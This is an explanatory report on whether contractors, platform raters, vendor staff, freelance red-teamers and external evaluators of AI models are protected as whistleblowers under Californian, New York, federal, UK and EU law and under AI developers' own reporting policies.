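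California's SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 also doesn't protect members of the public from retaliation, so a red-teamer who reported an incident this way could still lose her contract.

### How contractors dropped out of SB 53

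California's SB 53 covered contractors until its last weeks in the legislature, when the Assembly amended it on 5 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an Assembly analysis of the 2 September version, describes protection for "employees and contractors of large developers". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the amended version, which protects only "covered employees". The removal of contractors was deliberate, since a California Assembly committee analysis lists it among the changes.

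The change also went against the advice of an expert working group set up by Governor Gavin Newsom, which in June 2025 recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and advisers too. When the Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, why the September changes had been made, he said he could not recall the details.

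Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, explained to the Public Press why the law leaves out contractors. AI companies had raised the risk of bad publicity and of insiders revealing proprietary information. Gandhi said that if too many people had whistleblower protections, far more might use them unfairly. Contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, so including them could have meant many more reports.

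The argument about secrets is weaker, because SB 53 protects reports made inside the company, to the Attorney General or to a federal authority, but not to the press or a rival. It also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. Lawmakers could have extended the same confidential routes to contractors without letting anyone publish a developer's secrets.

### When a California contractor is legally an employee

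A freelancer may still have protection if the company was wrong to call her a contractor. Section 2775 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 2775*, contains what lawyers call the ABC test. A worker is an employee unless the company that hired her proves all of the following:

- A: she is free from its control and direction, both under the contract and in practice;
- B: her work is outside the usual course of its business;
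- C: she customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

A rating platform would struggle to meet part B, because supplying ratings is its business. It would also struggle to meet part A if it sets time limits and records keystrokes. A specialist who red-teams for several developers through her own firm is much more likely to be a true contractor, although a developer could still fail part B if it routinely tests its models.

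Platforms might argue that their raters fall under an exception to the ABC test for people who give feedback to a "data aggregator". The exception requires, among other conditions, that the company does not control the content of the feedback. A rater who has to apply detailed guidelines could reply that the platform does control it. If the exception applied, a court would use an older test that weighs several factors, mainly the company's control over the work.

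If the rater wins, she is the platform's employee, not the developer's. To bring a claim against the developer, she has to show that it was her employer too. Section 1102.5 also covers a "client employer", meaning a business that gets workers from a labor contractor for its usual work, but only if the work takes place on the client's "premises or worksite".

In *Morales-Garcia v. Better Produce, Inc* (2023), the Ninth Circuit found that companies that marketed strawberries were not client employers of the pickers who sued them. The pickers had worked on the farms where the strawberries grew, which were not the marketers' premises. Raters who work at home or in a vendor's office have the same problem. The client-employer law's definition of "worker", which Casemine reproduces, also leaves out professionals exempt from overtime pay, which could exclude some expert red-teamers.

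Courts can also find that two companies jointly employ someone because both control her work. Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* describes a 2021 case in which Shell was a joint employer of gas station staff whom another company had hired. Shell had dictated the stations' opening hours and a process for reimbursing labor costs. A rater could point to the developer's software, time limits and productivity tracking as evidence of control. But the Shell case was about wages, and a court might not use the same approach for retaliation. The ABC test may not help her either, because California's Supreme Court had declined to decide whether it applies to joint employment, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024).

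### State laws that cover dangers without a breach

New York protects independent contractors directly. Since 2022, section 740 of its Labor Law has defined "employee" to include independent contractors who work to further an employer's business and are not employers themselves. They can report a suspected breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. A freelance red-teamer hired in New York by a developer could report a dangerous model without having to prove that it might kill 50 people.

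The same law gives less protection to a rater on a platform, because section 740 covers reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". Her employer for this purpose is the platform, but the dangerous model belongs to the developer. To be protected, she would have to connect the danger to something the platform did, such as letting untrained people check medical answers. A vendor's employee has the same problem.

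New York's new AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. When the governor signed it in December 2025, the Public Press reported that the state would rely on its existing law to protect people who report safety concerns. The Act still helps them indirectly, because they can report a developer's violations of it under section 740.

Illinois employees also have protection outside SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure. LawAI notes that the general Illinois whistleblower law covers employees who believe in good faith that one of their employer's activities poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Illinois uses a three-part test similar to California's to decide who is an employee, so a misclassified freelancer may be covered. But because the activity has to be the employer's, a vendor's employee who warns about a developer's model may again not be covered.

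### Federal laws about public money and shareholders

Since 2009, the False Claims Act has protected any "employee, contractor, or agent" from retaliation for trying to stop fraud against the federal government. If a developer wins a federal contract by submitting safety results that a freelance red-teamer knows to be false, she can report the fraud, and the developer may not end her contract for doing so. She can also sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money it recovers. The Act does not apply without a false claim for government money, even if the model is dangerous.

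Another federal law, section 4712 of Title 41 of the US Code, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. It covers reports of breaches of law related to a federal contract or grant, or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. A similar law applies to contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

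This law could protect an employee of an evaluation organization with a federal grant, at least against her own employer. Protection is less certain for a vendor's employee. The vendor may count as a subcontractor if it labels data for a federal project, but probably not if it helps train a commercial chatbot that an agency later buys. The law does not cover most freelancers, although Congress extended it in 2016 to people who work under personal services contracts.

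Sarbanes-Oxley protects workers further down the contracting chain because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that advised or managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees. Lawson said she suffered retaliation after raising concerns that cost accounting overstated the funds' expenses, and Zang said he lost his job after objecting to a draft SEC filing. The companies argued that the Act protected only employees of public companies.

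The Court ruled six to three against the companies. Under the Act, no "contractor" of a public company may discharge "an employee" for reporting fraud. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that this must include the contractor's own employees, since a contractor can rarely dismiss anyone else's. The Act's history supported this reading, because Congress passed it after the collapse of the energy company Enron and wanted the outside accountants and lawyers who see a public company's fraud to be able to report it. If the Act protected only a public company's own staff, it would also protect almost nobody in the mutual fund industry.

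Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this could let a babysitter sue if her employer worked for a public company. Ginsburg answered that such cases had not arisen, and the Court left open exactly how far the protection went. Some lower courts have since read the decision narrowly, rejecting claims by contractors' employees when the fraud had little to do with the public company's shareholders.

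*Lawson* helps a vendor's employee if the AI developer is publicly traded, like Meta, or belongs to a publicly traded company, like Google. If she reports that Google has misled shareholders about who checks Gemini's medical answers, her vendor is not allowed to dismiss her for it. If she reports only that the answers are dangerous, the Act probably doesn't protect her. An evaluator's employee would also have to show that her organization was the developer's contractor, which is harder if the developer doesn't pay it.

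### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The broadest US proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to a committee. Neither it nor the House version, H.R.3460, is known to have become law.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security failings that might let someone steal an advanced model, any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" when AI creates a danger that is both substantial and specific, whether to national security or to the public's health or safety. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, gives the example of models that foster emotional attachment and contribute to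 psychotic episodes. SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk would probably not protect an employee who warned of this, but the bill could.

Gitau and colleagues object to the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". A whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The second part would be particularly hard for outsiders, because a rater seldom learns what a developer did about a fault. The bill makes this easier by requiring only a reasonable belief, but a whistleblower still needs some basis for that belief.

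The bill would make it easier for a contractor to prove why her work stopped. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the decision to end it. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. A contractor who won could get twice her lost pay, and the company could not force her to take her claim to arbitration.

Its main weakness for outsiders is that it defines an employer as anyone "who pays any compensation" to the person in exchange for work. A platform pays its raters and a developer pays the red-teamers it hires directly, so both would be employers. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 without pay, would have had no employer under this definition and probably no claim.

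Suppose a researcher's organization tests a developer's model under an unpaid partnership, and she discovers and reports that the developer has misled a federal regulator about the results. The bill would prevent her organization from dismissing her for the report, because the organization pays her. The developer does not, so the bill would not stop it from closing her account or asking her organization to take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues also conclude that the bill would not protect such researchers against the developer, and they propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public model under a written agreement.

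The developer could also end the whole partnership, which would hurt the researcher and all her colleagues. Her organization could not sue over that under the bill because it is not an individual.

### Who counts as a worker in Britain?

British law already covers many people who are not employees. The Employment Rights Act 1996 defines "worker" to include someone who agrees to do work personally for another party, unless that party is a client or customer of the person's own profession or business. Section 43K widens the definition for whistleblowing, and two of its extensions matter for AI.

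UK whistleblower law covers people whom a third party introduces or supplies, as long as they do not substantially set their own terms. A rater whom a staffing agency supplies to a developer would usually qualify. For whistleblowing purposes, her employer is whoever substantially determines the terms of her engagement. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2017 that this can be more than one organization, in a case brought by Chris Day, a junior doctor who wanted to sue the body that arranged his training as well as the hospital trust that employed him. A developer that decides a rater's hours and pay could therefore be liable alongside the agency. Writing the rating guidelines might not be enough to make the developer liable, since they govern the work itself more than the terms of engagement.

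The other extension covers people who work somewhere the company does not control, such as at home, even if they do not have to do the work personally. This could stop a platform from avoiding the law by letting raters send a substitute. Raters are still not covered if they are running a business and the platform is their customer.

British law also protects a worker who reports a failure to another organization, if she reasonably believes that organization is mainly responsible for it. This helps people at the bottom of a contracting chain. A vendor's worker in Manchester could warn the developer directly about a danger to users' health, and the vendor could not lawfully punish her for it. Section 1102.5 and the American bill do not provide for this as clearly.

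UK whistleblower law still does not protect genuinely self-employed consultants or most volunteers. The Court of Appeal held in 2025 that it does not cover ordinary job applicants either, so someone who notices a fault during a platform's unpaid entrance test is unlikely to be protected. Tribunals also generally require a strong connection to Britain, which a rater in Nairobi working for a British vendor would probably lack.

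The Employment Rights Act 2025 did not change the definition of "worker", though it made sexual harassment an explicit subject of protected disclosures from April 2026. In 2024 the government promised to consult on merging the categories of employee and worker. Merging them would give some workers more rights, but a consultant who is truly in business for herself would still be self-employed.

### How the laws apply to four outsiders

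Each person in the table is assumed to work where the law applies and to report a problem with the developer's model. The developer hires the red-teamer directly, while the evaluator's employee has no contract with the developer.

| Law | Platform rater | Vendor's employee | Freelance red-teamer | Evaluator's employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 (breaches of law) | Only if misclassified as a contractor | Yes, against the vendor; against the developer only if it is also her employer | Only if misclassified | Yes, against her own organization |
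| SB 53 (catastrophic risk without a breach) | No | No, unless the developer is also her employer and she has a safety role | Only if misclassified and in a safety role | No |
| New York, section 740 | Against the platform, for its own practices | Against the vendor, for its own practices | Yes, including for dangers without a breach | Against her organization, for its own practices |
| False Claims Act (fraud on the federal government) | Yes, against the platform | Yes, against the vendor | Yes, against the developer | Yes, against her organization; uncertain against the developer |
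| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Probably not | If the vendor is a federal contractor or subcontractor | Only under a personal services contract | If her organization has a federal contract or grant |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (publicly traded developer, shareholder fraud) | Uncertain | Probably, against the vendor | Uncertain | Only if her organization is the developer's contractor |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Against the platform | Against the vendor | Against the developer | Against her organization, not the developer |
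| UK, Employment Rights Act 1996 | Probably, if she is not in business for herself | Yes, including for reports to the developer | Only if she is not in business for herself | Yes, against her organization; rarely against the developer |

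## Does EU law protect contractors and suppliers who report on AI models?

EU law protects contractors and suppliers' staff if they work in the EU and report a suspected breach of EU law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive, covers freelancers, volunteers and subcontractors' employees. Unlike most of the US and UK laws, it also forbids retaliation by companies that never paid the person. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A rater in Nairobi can also report to EU authorities, but EU law probably won't protect her job.

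Each member state had to pass a law that meets the Directive's minimum standards, and a worker who suffers retaliation relies on that law in a national court. States may give workers more protection than the Directive requires.

### Whom the Directive protects

Article 4 covers people who learned of a breach through their work. At a minimum, this includes employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone "working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". A freelance rater or red-teamer therefore doesn't have to prove she is an employee. An unpaid tester like Nathan Labenz would probably count as a volunteer.

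EU law protects people after their work ends and can protect them before it starts. Someone who notices a breach during a platform's unpaid entrance test can report it with the protection given to job applicants, whereas British law would probably not protect her.

Article 5 covers breaches at the person's own organization or at another one that she is in contact with through her work, so a vendor's employee can report the developer. The contact is obvious if she uses the developer's software and guidelines, but if she knows only a project nickname, the developer could argue that she was in contact only with the vendor.

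Article 4 also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives from retaliation, along with organizations the whistleblower owns or works for. If a developer ends its partnership with an external evaluator because one of the evaluator's researchers reported it, the evaluator has a claim of its own, which it would not have under the American AI Whistleblower Protection Act. A European vendor that loses its contract because one of its raters reported could make the same claim.

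### Companies, authorities and the press

Article 8 requires companies with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel for their own workers. They may, but need not, open it to freelancers and to contractors' and suppliers' staff. A developer can therefore lawfully exclude a vendor's rater from its channel, and a platform can exclude its freelancers. People who can use the channel should get an acknowledgment within seven days and feedback within a further three months.

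An outsider who cannot use an internal channel can go straight to a public authority under Article 10. Member states should encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. The authority must follow up and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. An authority that receives a report meant for another must forward it to the right one, which helps a rater who can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is a matter for the privacy or product safety regulator.

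Each state decides whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified still has protection from retaliation.

Article 15 protects people who go public, but only in certain situations:

- they reported to an authority, either directly or after trying the company, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- they reasonably believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible;
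- they reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

If Sama's annotators had worked in Spain, they could have argued that the footage from Meta's glasses met the second condition, because nobody can undo a stranger's viewing of a private video. A rater who tells a journalist about one wrong chatbot answer would have a much weaker case.

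### Reprisals, secrecy and waivers

Article 19 of the EU Whistleblower Directive forbids "any form of retaliation", including threats. Its examples include several that can hurt people outside the company, such as ending a contract for goods or services early, causing a loss of business or income, and blacklisting someone through an informal industry agreement. Retaliation can also be an omission, so a platform could break the law if it stops sending a worker tasks, even if it leaves her account open.

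The law is less clear about a freelance contract that runs out and isn't renewed, because the list mentions failure to renew only for temporary employment contracts. But the list is not exhaustive, and a freelancer could still claim for lost income. A tester whose account the developer closes would also have to rely on the general ban on retaliation.

Article 21 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a worker shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and whoever caused it must prove that they had good grounds. If a platform closed a rater's account, she wouldn't need to know how many other accounts it closes each month, because the platform would have to justify closing hers. However, an anonymous reporter may have to identify herself to use this rule, and the platform could reply that it didn't know she had reported anything.

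Under the same article, a whistleblower is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement, or for trade secret, copyright or data protection claims, if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is therefore safer sending an authority only the prompts that show the fault than the whole project archive. She is also not liable for how she obtained the material, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. Breaking Outlier's rule against keeping records outside the platform would therefore not by itself make her liable, but hacking into the developer's servers could.

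Article 24 stops companies from removing these rights by contract, including through a clause that sends future disputes to arbitration. Member states must also give whistleblowers access to free, independent advice and penalize companies that retaliate. People who knowingly report false information face penalties too, but those who had reasonable grounds to believe it was true remain protected.

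### What the AI Act added in August 2026

The Directive applies only to certain areas of EU law, such as product safety, consumer protection, public health and privacy. Until August 2026, people disagreed about whether the AI Act was among them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Act was already covered because it is a product safety law. The Commission held that protection would not automatically extend to breaches of the Act before 2 August 2026, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026).

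Article 87 of the AI Act settled this from that date by applying the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act and to the people who make them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 87. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the article with its original wording and start date.

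The amendment did change what counts as a breach. It postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, so failing to meet them is usually not yet a breach. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban includes systems that foreseeably produce such images because the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A tutor in the EU who saw what xAI's tutors described could report that as a breach.

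The most useful duties for red-teamers and evaluators are those on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duties already apply to models released since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

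The Directive is less helpful to a rater who reports that a chatbot recommends adult doses for small children, because she must have reasonable grounds to think the problem falls under EU law. She doesn't have to be right, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts, but her report needs some connection to a rule, such as one on product safety. New York's law would not require a freelance red-teamer to show such a connection.

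The Directive generally doesn't cover complaints about working conditions. Lawmakers left worker protection out of its scope, according to a Council of the European Union summary of the final negotiations. In Europe, Ed Stackhouse would therefore have had to explain how rushed ratings led Google to break a safety rule, not just complain about his time limits.

People who test unreleased models face a further problem, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market (text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory). A red-teamer could still report a breach that is "very likely to occur", for example if the developer plans to release the model next week without the required evaluation. It is less clear what an embedded evaluator could do about a model that the developer uses only internally. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to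 the Directive for people in the AI industry, could not say whether risks from such use would qualify.

The Directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place, which could prevent some government testers from relying on it.

### Differences between member states

All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. But in 2024 the European Commission found that several of those laws had gaps in the breaches they covered or in their protection from retaliation. States also differ in when they protect people who go to the press.

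National laws implementing the Directive may leave a gap for AI. The Directive has an annex listing the EU laws it covers, and the EU has amended the Directive several times as it passed new laws, such as the Digital Markets Act. When it passed the AI Act, it relied on Article 87 of that Act instead of amending the Directive. A national statute that copies the annex may therefore not mention AI. A worker could argue that this makes no difference, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly in national courts. An employer could reply that the national statute determines which reports are protected. The worker has the better argument, but she might need a court to confirm it.

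### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool on 24 November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The Commission offers it to people "professionally connected" to the provider of a general-purpose model or of certain AI systems. Pingen lists contractors among the intended users and AIWI adds suppliers, so a rater who works for a vendor should be able to use it.

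She can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the staff ask her questions without learning who she is. They should confirm receipt within seven working days and tell her within 14 working days whether the AI Office can handle the case. She should get feedback on the office's actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to pass on anything that identifies them. AIWI gave limited advice on the tool's policies, so it is not fully independent, and it says it can't verify how the safeguards work in practice. The Commission has not published how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports.

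Reporting to an EU body gives the same legal protection as reporting to a national authority. But the AI Office invites a wider range of reports than the law protects. According to AIWI, it also welcomes information about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, even if they don't break the law. A rater who reports a model's dangerous answer to the AI Office could therefore have no protection from retaliation if she had no reason to suspect a breach.

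The AI Office can investigate what a rater can't see. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require developers to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, so a report may not lead to visible action for some time.

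Whistleblowers need to choose the right form, because the AI Office also runs two complaint channels that require a name. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, anyone may use the general channel to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly. The other channel is for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The trade publication PPC Land reports that a developer accused through this channel can get access to the file as part of its defense. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page directs people with a professional connection to the anonymous tool instead.

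### The general-purpose AI Code of Practice

Developers can also make promises to outsiders voluntarily. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk. One is telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year. Another is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they acquired while working for the developer. This could include contractors as well as employees, and it goes further than the Directive in that it concerns risks rather than breaches.

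Developers that sign the Code normally have to let qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. Developers may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. After release, they have to give some outside evaluators free access to the model. They must not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model and publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting user data and following the developer's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. This protection resembles the safe harbor that Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed in 2024.

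These promises are weaker than statutory rights. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The July 2026 amendment describes the Code as having limited legal effect, and following the Code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act. If a developer closed a tester's account, she could tell the AI Office that the developer had broken its promise, but the Code doesn't give her a right to compensation.

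### The same breach reported from Spain and from Nairobi

Suppose a developer sells a model with systemic risk in the EU and must evaluate whether it helps users with biological weapons. It sends thousands of the model's answers to two vendors. The raters' instructions are to mark every answer as safe without reading it, because the developer needs the results for its compliance file. A self-employed annotator in Valencia gets these instructions through a platform, and an employee of an outsourcing firm in Nairobi gets them from her supervisor.

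Both women have good reason to suspect that the developer breached its duty to evaluate the model. If both report through the AI Office's tool on Monday 1 March 2027, each should receive a confirmation by 10 March and learn by 19 March whether the AI Office can take the case. The AI Office can act on either report, because the breach would be the developer's wherever the rater is located.

The two raters' positions differ if they lose their work in April.

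| | Annotator in Valencia | Employee in Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Can she use the AI Office's tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Must a company open its internal channel to her? | No, neither the platform nor the developer | Not under EU law, if her employer is a Kenyan firm |
| Can the vendor enforce her NDA over the report? | No, if she disclosed only what seemed necessary | Depends on the law and court that govern her contract |
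| Who has to explain why she lost her work? | The company that ended it | Depends on Kenyan law |
| Can she claim against the developer? | Yes, if it caused the loss | Doubtful and untested |

The annotator in Valencia may still have trouble enforcing her rights if the platform is American and its terms choose California law. Koivula and Koch think someone based in the EU is protected even if their contract is under foreign law. AIWI, which Koch founded, describes the protection more narrowly, as applying to people whose contracts are under EU law. Article 24 supports the broader view, since otherwise a platform could avoid the Directive by choosing another country's law. But even if a Spanish court agreed, she might have trouble collecting compensation if the company has no assets in Europe.

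The Nairobi employee fits the wording of Article 4 because she works under the direction of a supplier. No article limits the Directive to people in Europe, but it binds member states, which can't tell a Kenyan court how to treat a dismissal by a Kenyan employer. AIWI concludes that people outside the EU can use the tool but get no EU protection from retaliation. Koivula and Koch make an exception for people abroad with an EU employment contract, which few employees of a Kenyan outsourcing firm are likely to have.

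Her argument would be strongest if an EU-based developer had told the vendor to remove her. If the developer made that decision in Paris, for example, the retaliation would have begun in France, and she could ask a French court to apply French whistleblower law to it. No court is known to have ruled on such a claim. EU supply-chain law may give her another way to complain about some large companies. Otherwise, her main protection is anonymity, which the vendor's task logs could make difficult to maintain.

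## Are AI companies' own reporting channels open to outsiders?

Some companies' published policies open their reporting channels to outsiders. OpenAI accepts safety concerns from anyone who provides services to it, and Google's Code of Conduct applies to its "extended workforce" as well as its employees. Anthropic's published policy seems to let evaluators report, but only breaches of a single document. Meta and xAI have published too little for a rater to know whether she could use their channels. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel, but only for certain employees.

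### Not covered or not published

Google and Meta keep their policies on reporting concerns private, so a rater may be protected and never find out. If she could read that a policy excluded her, she would know to look elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit concerned with AI risk grades nine developers, gave both companies full marks for the range of people their policies protect. It relied mainly on their answers to a survey. All three companies that answered the question about who is covered said they protected contractors, research collaborators and vendors with access to company systems.

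A GlobalLogic rater can't cite a survey answer to her manager as a policy. Google scored 2 out of 10 for making its policy easy to find.

| Developer | Can outsiders use the channel? | Is model safety in scope? | Can they stay anonymous? | Who receives reports? | Is retaliation against non-employees ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, if they provide services to it; vendors' staff may have to try their employer first | Yes | Yes | Compliance team | Yes |
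| Anthropic | Evaluators apparently; vendors' staff unclear | Only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently, for those the policy covers |
| Google | Yes, for the extended workforce | Yes by its own account; policy not published | Unclear | Several channels under its Code of Conduct | Yes |
| Meta | Yes by its own account; policy not published | Procedure under development | Planned for employees | Governance staff and two executives | By its own account; policy not published |
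| Microsoft | Yes, through a public portal | Unclear for outsiders | Yes | Compliance staff | Unclear for model-safety reports |
| xAI | Not published | Employees may take imminent public dangers to the authorities | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Meta told the institute that it was writing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Meta's description of the procedure mentions only employees. Reports would ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who may have been involved in the decision being reported.

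Microsoft is not among the nine developers, although the Future of Life Institute says it publishes yearly whistleblowing statistics. The entry for xAI is based on the company's public statement about its employees and on a survey it answered in 2025. That statement applied to the tutors who worked on Grok if they were employees, but it doesn't mention contractors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

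OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most useful of these documents to a rater. It covers any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, third parties or society, and its examples include unsafe outputs and gaps in red-teaming or launch processes. The rater doesn't have to suspect a breach of law or foresee 50 deaths, so a concern about a chatbot that recommends adult doses of medicine for small children would qualify.

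An outsider can report through OpenAI's Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages. Staff can ask her questions through the line without learning who she is. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticized an earlier arrangement in which reports went through the company's lawyers, who would also have to defend the company.

A footnote makes the position of vendors' staff less clear. OpenAI asks its extended workforce to go to their primary employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer will then inform OpenAI "as appropriate". The footnote is in the section on misconduct, so a rater could argue that it doesn't cover concerns about a dangerous model. A cautious rater would probably follow it anyway, and the vendor would then decide whether to tell OpenAI.

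OpenAI also handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently after receiving them. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns. It says the purpose of reviewing a safety concern is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and that the review is not a formal investigation. The compliance team can take a concern to senior leadership or a board committee, or conclude that the decision was properly made.

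OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, and staff who break this rule can lose their jobs. That could deter an OpenAI manager from having a rater removed from a project, but the rule doesn't bind a vendor that stops sending her tasks. She also may not be able to enforce the rule, since, as AIWI points out, internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly.

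Unpaid testers are a borderline case, because whether someone like Nathan Labenz "provides services" is debatable. In EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, an annex extends the protections to volunteers, suppliers and subcontractors where EU law requires it. But OpenAI lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so it could still remove a tester who discussed an unreleased model with friends, as Labenz did.

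Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how Anthropic will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published it after November 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) could cite only a public summary of three channels for employees. AIWI noted that Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though it seems to let research partners and evaluation organizations report too. People can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside system.

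An evaluator who learns that Anthropic skipped a required test could probably use this channel. A rater who wants to report the answers about children's doses could use it only if the policy covered her and the answers also breached the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that it had not published when AIWI reviewed this channel's policy.

AIWI also cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would bring about 95% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

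### How a rater's concern can get lost

Suppose a rater at an outsourcing firm notices wrong doses in several of a model's answers. She marks each answer as unsafe, and the developer receives her ratings as data. In this sense, her ordinary work is already a kind of reporting, and vendors have good reason to pass her ratings on because the client pays them to find bad answers.

The rater believes the fault is systematic, and that she and her colleagues are missing other cases because none of them has medical training. This doesn't fit on the rating form, so she tells her team lead, who has a daily target and would have to take people off rating to look into it. If the team lead passes it on, it goes to the vendor's account manager, whose job is to keep the client.

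The account manager has the strongest commercial reason to stop the report, because it reveals problems with the vendor as well as the model. The developer may ask why unqualified people have been checking medical answers and whether it should pay for their work. The vendor may also have promised the developer qualified raters. The account manager could pass on the finding that the model gets some doses wrong, which doesn't hurt the vendor, and leave out the doubts about the ratings.

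At the developer, the message reaches whoever manages the vendor. That person may be responsible for delivering the ratings on time and may not work on safety. If each of the three intermediaries passes on 60% of the concerns they receive, about 22% reach the developer's safety staff. The rater can't tell whether her concern stopped with her team lead or the developer considered and rejected it.

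A direct channel to the developer would avoid all three, but developers' codes of conduct for suppliers mostly don't provide one for this purpose. Google, for example, asks suppliers in its code to run their own confidential channels and protect the workers who use them. Such codes chiefly cover how the supplier treats its workers and runs its business, so they are poorly suited to reports of a fault in the client's model. OpenAI also has a supplier code, and notes that vendors' staff may be subject to their employer's rules instead of, or as well as, OpenAI's.

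The vendors' own channels have the same limitation. Appen is an Australian listed company, and Australian law requires such companies to have a whistleblower policy. The law also protects individuals who supply services to the company, which could include a freelance rater. But the law covers only misconduct or dangers at Appen itself. A rater contracted to a foreign subsidiary might also have to argue that the law applies to her.

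Scale AI's guidelines for Outlier workers give no address for reporting dangerous answers, and Sama's annotators reportedly couldn't flag footage recorded without consent. None of the four vendors, including GlobalLogic, is known to promise to pass on a rater's concern about a client's model to the client.

### Bug bounties and flaw reports

An outsider can also report a concern to an AI developer the way a security researcher reports a software flaw. Software companies have long accepted such reports from strangers, and many pay for them through bug bounties. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company privately, gives it time, often 90 days, to fix the flaw, and then publishes the finding.

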